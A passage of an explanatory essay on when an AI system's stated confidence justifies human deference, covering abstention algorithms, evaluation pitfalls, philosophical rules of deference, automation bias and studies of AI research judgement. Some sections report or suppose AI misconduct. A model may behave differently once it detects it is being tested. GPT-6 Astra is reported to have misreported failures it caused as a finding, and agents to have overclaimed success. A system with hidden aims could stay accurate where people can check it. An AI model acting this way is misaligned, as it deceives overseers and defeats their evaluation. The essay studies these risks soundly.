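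The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled examples. It then looks for an alternative classifier that gives the same labels on those examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. Where the two disagree, the labelled examples can't show which is right, so the algorithm abstains. It repeats the search until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs.

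Suppose inputs are numbers, and we know that the correct rule labels an input positive if it lies in some interval. The positive training examples run from 2 to 5, and the nearest negative ones are 1 and 8. The first classifier uses the interval from 2 to 5. An alternative that extends the interval to 7.9 fits the training examples equally well. If many new inputs lie between 5 and 7.9, the algorithm abstains on that region.

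The guarantee holds because the correct rule fits all the training examples and is therefore one of the alternatives. If the first classifier mislabelled more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs without abstaining, the correct rule would differ from it on more than $\epsilon$ of them, and the search could not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs of the same kind.

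With $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, both the share of new inputs that it labels wrongly and the share of familiar inputs that it declines are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. For intervals, $d$ is 2. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 new inputs and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is about 7.6%, and a million of each brings it down to about 0.9%. Those are large numbers for one of the simplest rules imaginable, and a neural network is vastly more flexible.

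The other drawback is that the algorithm may decline any share of unfamiliar inputs, even all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show only that the share of new inputs declined is at most the share of familiar inputs declined plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.3 and the algorithm declines 2% of familiar inputs, it may decline up to 32% of new ones. If the distributions don't overlap, it may decline every new input.

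Goldwasser and colleagues warn that these abstentions could mainly affect groups missing from the training data. For a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people, they recommend collecting more varied photographs instead of using their method.

They also showed why seeing the whole batch matters. They found a few handwritten letters that a classifier mislabelled, then made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each. Each copy looks normal on its own, so a system that judges letters separately can't detect a problem, but one that compares the batch with the training data can detect that one shape has become far more common. Access to the batch is also why the guarantee doesn't conflict with the proof that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone.

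Rejectron has to find the best-fitting classifier, which can be extremely slow even for simple kinds of rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduced the computation by letting the algorithm reject an entire test set. If it accepts the set, its error rate there must be low, and it must normally accept a set that comes from the training distribution. One of their methods compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the training and test sets, and rejects the test set if they differ too much.

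This works efficiently for some simple rules, such as dividing inputs with a flat boundary, but only if the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. Rejecting a whole set can also be wasteful, because a few hundred strange scans might make the system reject thousands of ordinary ones.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if nothing is assumed about the training data, any efficient algorithm for rejecting whole test sets can be turned into one for picking out individual inputs to reject. Researchers already had strong reasons to think that picking out individual inputs is intractable even for flat boundaries, and those reasons now apply to rejecting whole sets too. The difficulty disappears for flat boundaries if the algorithm can request labels for examples of its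 choice before it sees the test set.

These guarantees are far from covering a chatbot. Nobody can specify a manageable set of rules that is sure to include the correct answer to every question, and users want answers before a batch of questions has arrived. The batch method could still be useful for reviewing decisions already made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily on an image filter's decisions to find groups of images that people should inspect.

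### How a model can pass a test and still fail in use

The result of any test depends on how the replies are graded. Moon compared three automatic graders with human labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. Two were language models, which agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of replies. The third, a simple program that looked for listed answers and standard phrases, agreed on only 83.8%. Much of the difficulty was in recognising abstention, because models often expressed it indirectly. Even a good grader may not be accurate enough to verify a strict target. If it marks 2% of right answers as wrong, a flawless system appears to have a selective risk of 2%, so the grader can't be used to show that the risk is below 1%. A grader that shares the model's misconceptions makes the risk look too low, because it accepts the errors they have in common.

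Training on the test's format can also produce good scores that don't carry over to other prompts. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain under prompts that stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered at least as many. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when he added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". Training with four thresholds largely stopped the model from answering fewer questions at lower thresholds, but the same instruction still made it answer 93% of questions. A good test therefore varies the wording as well as the thresholds. Terven and colleagues varied the thresholds by using ones absent from training.

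A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tests that state a penalty for wrong answers are especially easy to detect, because ordinary users rarely announce a scoring rule. If training rewarded abstention mainly in prompts that look like tests, the model might abstain there and guess everywhere else. Adding more questions in the same format wouldn't reveal this. Testers can check for it by placing the same questions in ordinary conversations and comparing how often the model abstains, but this check fails if the model can detect those questions as tests too.

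The hardest problem is that nobody can sample situations that nobody has foreseen. The closest substitute is to leave whole kinds of question out of development and test on those. AbstentionBench, for example, has six kinds of unanswerable question, so a developer could train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each kind. But for predicting performance on new kinds of question, each kind counts as one observation, however many questions it contains. If the model passed all six times, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing with a seventh kind would be about 39%. Even that figure assumes that the six results are independent and that the seventh kind resembles the first six as much as they resemble one another.

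## When an AI system's confidence justifies deference

Tests and guarantees describe how a system performs over many questions, but a person reading one answer has to decide whether to adopt it. Philosophers have studied the same decision about answers from human experts, and their work helps identify what must be true of an AI system before it makes sense to defer to it.

### Adopting an expert's probability

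The simplest rule is that on learning that an expert's probability for a claim is $x$, one should adopt $x$. If $\pi$ is the person's own probability, $P$ the expert's and $A$ the claim, then

$$\pi\bigl(A \mid P(A) = x\bigr) = x$$

Many people defer to weather forecasts. They have no view of their own about whether it will rain tomorrow, so if the forecast gives a 70% chance, they plan for 70%.

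Calibration makes it sensible to defer to an AI system's confidence. Someone who knows only that a calibrated system gave an answer with 70% confidence should also be 70% confident in it.

But people usually know more than that. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who can see black clouds overhead should put the chance higher. The rule therefore applies only when the expert has used all the relevant information the person has. A doctor who has examined a patient often has relevant information that a classifier given only a photograph lacks.

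Even a system that is calibrated on average may do much worse on the kind of case at hand.

### When some of the cases are unfamiliar

Take a system that sometimes gives an answer with 95% confidence. On familiar cases these answers are right 95% of the time, and on unfamiliar ones 50% of the time. If a share $u$ of them concerns unfamiliar cases, the share that is right is

$$0.95(1-u) + 0.5u = 0.95 - 0.45u$$

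The table compares two values of $u$ with two thresholds for answering and with the accuracy of a person who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case. The thresholds apply when an error does 3 or 9 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

| Unfamiliar share | Answers that are right | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% | Person who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | Passes | Barely passes | Should follow the system |
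| 40% | 77% | Passes | Fails | Should follow their own judgement |

Whether to defer depends on whether the system is more reliable than the person and whether it is reliable enough to act on. When 40% of the answers concern unfamiliar cases and the threshold for acting is 90%, the person does better than the system, but neither meets the threshold, so the sensible choice is to look for more evidence.

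Here $u$ is the share of unfamiliar cases among answers given with 95% confidence, which may differ from their share among all cases. Suppose 30% of all cases are unfamiliar, and the system's 95%-confidence answers are right 95% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If the system gives 95% confidence equally often on both kinds, $u$ is 30% and these answers are right 81.5% of the time. If it gives 95% confidence on 60% of familiar cases but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, $u$ falls to 12.5% and accuracy rises to about 89%. A system that becomes more cautious on unfamiliar inputs therefore deserves more trust when it is confident, even if its remaining confident answers on those inputs are right only half the time.

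A person who can recognise unfamiliar cases can do better still. With $u$ at 40%, someone who follows the system on familiar cases and their own judgement on the rest is right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the system alone and 80% for the person alone. Unfamiliar cases are sometimes easy to recognise, as when a hospital has just bought a new type of scanner. With a chatbot, users usually have to guess, because they don't know what was in the training data.

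### Experts who doubt their own expertise

The simple rule has a logical problem too. Suppose Alice wants to follow whichever of two forecasters, Bob and Carol, is the real expert. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that he is the expert. If Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, the rule requires her to adopt all his probabilities, including his 80% for that claim. But her probability for it has to be 100%, because she is supposing it is true. So she can't follow the rule on every question if the expert is at all unsure of being the expert, as a good expert should be.

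The philosophers Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors propose a weaker rule, Total Trust. On learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity $X$ is at least $t$, a person's own estimate should also be at least $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[X \mid \mathbb{E}_P[X] \ge t\bigr] \ge t$$

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. An expert will give the disease a probability of 90% if it is present and 20% if it is absent. Someone who knows this and hears "90%" should be 100% sure that the disease is present. The simple rule of adopting the expert's probability therefore fails, but Total Trust holds because 100% is at least 90%.

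Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, they would be at least as happy to have it made with the expert's probabilities as with their own. Total Trust is also equivalent to the person expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as they are by every measure that rewards honest reporting, such as the Brier score. In the example, the person's 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and the expert's probabilities have an expected score of 0.025. The known proofs cover cases with a finite number of possibilities.

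An AI system's uncertainty about its own reliability is no reason to ignore it, provided its probability already takes that uncertainty into account. The weaker rule also suits decisions with a threshold. Someone who needs 75% confidence to act can rely on the system's "95%" as long as it warrants at least 75% confidence, even if it isn't exact. In the example with 40% unfamiliar cases, a stated 95% warrants only 77% confidence, so the system fails Total Trust but is still good enough for that decision. Deference can therefore be limited to particular decisions.

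This result has two qualifications that matter for AI. It assumes that the decision-maker has the same aims as the person who defers. Also, a person who can learn the expert's probability and use it to revise their own will expect to do at least as well by deciding for themselves as by handing over the decision.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers what should happen to a person's own reasons once they have found a better judge. He focuses on what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, systems that are much better placed than the user to know about some subject.

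AI Preemptionism, as Lange calls it, is the view that the output of an AI authority should replace the user's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. It extends a view of human authority defended by Linda Zagzebski and others. The main argument for AI Preemptionism is about track records. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its user 70% of the time. If the user follows their own judgement in a random fifth of cases and defers in the rest, their accuracy is 86%, compared with 90% if they always defer. Anything short of full deference therefore seems to make the user's beliefs less accurate.

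Lange raises three objections to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict, and he thinks they apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. First, users may know something that the system doesn't, but its good record and hidden reasoning can lead them to assume it has already considered it. Second, people who trust a bad authority may keep trusting it, because they have set aside the reasons that might have exposed it. Third, someone who gives up their own reasons and gets only a verdict no longer understands why they believe it, like a doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis.

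Language models often hedge, so Lange's claim in the second objection that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt needs updating. However, these hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

Constantin and Grundmann, whom Lange cites, defend replacement by arguing that an authority's judgement gives a layperson reason to distrust their own handling of the evidence. On this account, the person sets aside their reasons for or against the claim but keeps their reasons for thinking that the source is an authority. Someone who trusts a bad expert can therefore still notice failed predictions and withdraw that trust. To the third objection, a defender can reply that understanding and true belief are different goals, and that a patient may care only about getting the right drug.

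There is also a risk of counting evidence twice. If a doctor notices a rash and adjusts the system's verdict for it, but the system has already taken the rash into account, the doctor gives the rash too much weight. The doctor can avoid this by adding only evidence the system did not have.

Lange's own proposal is to treat the output as one reason among others, though a weighty one. A user should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

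- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of the four grounds applies, the user defers without weighing anything, which makes the proposal closer to replacement than its name, the total evidence view, suggests. A defender of replacement who allows people to question the authority's credentials would accept at least the first two grounds, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do with independent evidence.

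The arithmetic suggests when this disagreement matters. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, a system gives it 90%, and a doctor has separate evidence that would by itself give it 30%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent given the truth, one multiplies their odds:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 3.9$$

This is a probability of about 79%. The doctor's evidence doesn't change which answer is more likely, but it would change the decision if the threshold for acting were 80%. If the system had given only 60%, the combined figure would be 39%, and the doctor should reject the claim. Weighing the doctor's evidence against the system's confidence therefore makes the most difference when the system is unsure or the threshold is high.

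Lange's conditions are hard to apply to a general chatbot because nobody has validated it for a clearly defined area, so users can't easily tell when a question falls outside the area where it is reliable. Asking a second model is an easy way to look for disagreement, but agreement is weaker evidence because both models may have learned the same misconception. Lange accepts that few current systems will qualify as authorities, though he thinks medical imaging systems with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical validation come close.

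He also argues that his view helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This seems optimistic for a system that is nearly always right. If such reasons arise in one case in a hundred, a doctor who defers in the other 99 gets little practice.

### Trusting too much and too little

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of those using it did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

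Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two faults that can produce this result. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at readily available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They consider weak bias a kind of negligence. Strong bias troubles them more, because the operator treats the machine as a higher authority and so fails in a duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

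That duty is a moral claim, and someone who cares only about accuracy could reject it. Following a machine against visible evidence is a mistake only if the evidence is more reliable than the machine when the two conflict. A temperature gauge that shows which engine is on fire is probably more reliable, but a vague feeling that the checklist is wrong probably isn't.

People also reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount or override an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgement. They note that only one of the studies they reviewed on excessive trust in automation covers this opposite error.

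When a question has only two possible answers, overriding an AI system improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its user overrides it in 20, including 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. The user has corrected most of the errors but has also replaced 12 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 86%. Users could test whether to trust their own doubts by recording every override and checking later how many were right.

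### Routing each case to the machine or the person

Some systems make this choice automatically. In what researchers call learning to defer, a program decides for each case whether the machine answers or passes the case to a person. ("Defer" here means that the machine gives way to the person, not the reverse.)

The ideal rule compares the two on the particular case. If $x$ is the input, $Y$ the right answer, $M$ the person's answer and $c$ the cost of the person's time, the machine should pass the case on when

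$$P(M = Y \mid x) - c \;>\; \max_k P(Y = k \mid x)$$

A simple confidence threshold uses only the machine's chance of being correct if it picks the most likely answer. Learning to defer also estimates the person's chance of being correct.

An invented skin clinic shows the benefit. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier and a doctor on three kinds of photograph.

| Photograph | Share of cases | Classifier | Doctor |
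|---|---|---|---|
| Common mole | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| Rare disease | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Too blurred to judge | 10% | 50% | 50% |

A doctor and a classifier diagnosing diseases from photographs are each right 80% of the time alone. If the doctor takes the rare diseases and the classifier takes everything else, together they are right 86% of the time. A confidence threshold would also send blurred photographs to the doctor, which would take up time without improving accuracy. It is best to retake those photographs, so a practical system needs abstention as a third option.

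This approach requires past cases that include both the right answer and the person's own answer, which are expensive to collect. The router must also be able to tell the groups apart. If it mistakes a new disease for a common mole, it will leave the case to the classifier when the doctor is most needed. Routing therefore doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the router is itself a trained model and can be wrong about them.

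Human accuracy can change as well. A doctor who was 80% accurate on rare diseases may do worse when every case is difficult, or after years without seeing ordinary ones. Another doctor may have different strengths. The method also assigns each case to either the doctor or the AI system, so it loses any benefit of combining information from both.

### Judgements that nobody can quickly check

All these comparisons need a record of right and wrong answers. For some important judgements, such as which research project to fund, the outcome may take years to appear or never become clear. Researchers then have to measure an AI system against the opinions of experts.

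In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Before discussion, one expert researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The team built the benchmark from these confident preferences, kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

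The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models tested had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which suggests more than luck. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, so broad ability does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

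Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor scores. Models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. The simple deference principle doesn't work with such a model, because if a proposal gets 70% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, there is no single $x$ to adopt.

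The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would lead to good research, so the 77% isn't a human success rate at picking good research. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is also an estimate for pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

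Larger studies in other fields suggest the same conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a leading conference and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. According to a summary of the paper, current models were persistently biased towards optimism. If that means they approve weak proposals too readily, a model's approval is weaker evidence than its criticism.

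In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model with 14 billion parameters did much better after training on the scientists' ratings, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model trained on their ratings may learn this preference, in which case its agreement with experts would overstate how well it recognises good ideas.

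### When AI systems judge their own work

People often ask a model to check its own answer or report how well a task went. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met that standard.

An AI system can confidently present a flaw in its own experiment as a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it, because they could not tell from a statement such as "the model failed on 22% of runs" that Astra had caused the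 failures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gain. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." Epoch could measure the gain, so it didn't have to rely on the agents' own account, but people may have only that account when no such measurement exists.

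### Handing over decisions about AI safety

Some researchers think declining to defer also carries a serious risk. Baig and colleagues note that if AI speeds up AI development, people may not be able to reduce the new risks fast enough without also automating safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute expects AI systems to work on high-stakes tasks that humans will not be able to evaluate, and is particularly concerned about systems used for AI research. It calls for benchmarks on tasks without a single checkable solution, such as giving research advice.

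The earlier formula for the confidence threshold clarifies this argument. If the harm from an error is 9 times the benefit of a right decision, the threshold is 90% when waiting is harmless and 50% when the harm from waiting is 4 times that benefit. Someone who thinks delay is very dangerous can therefore reasonably hand over decisions to a less reliable system. But nobody can measure the harm from waiting for a problem of this kind, and a high enough guess will justify handing over almost anything. Irreversible decisions raise the threshold because they make errors more harmful.

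A handover also requires more than accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved an equivalence between trust and decisions, but it assumes shared aims, which calibration does not test. A system with different aims could give accurate probabilities on every question that people can check, and still recommend research that served those aims where they can't. Its track record would not distinguish it from a trustworthy system.

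Good results on checkable tasks are also weak evidence of good performance on tasks that are hard to check, for the same reason that accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. One partial remedy is to pick some of the system's hard decisions at random, so that they are representative of the rest, and check them thoroughly, even at great expense. As with test questions, 300 checked decisions without a serious error would give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, as long as the checks were sound and the system could not tell which decisions people would check. For research proposals, this would mean carrying out some that the system had ranked low as well as some it had ranked high, and waiting for the results.
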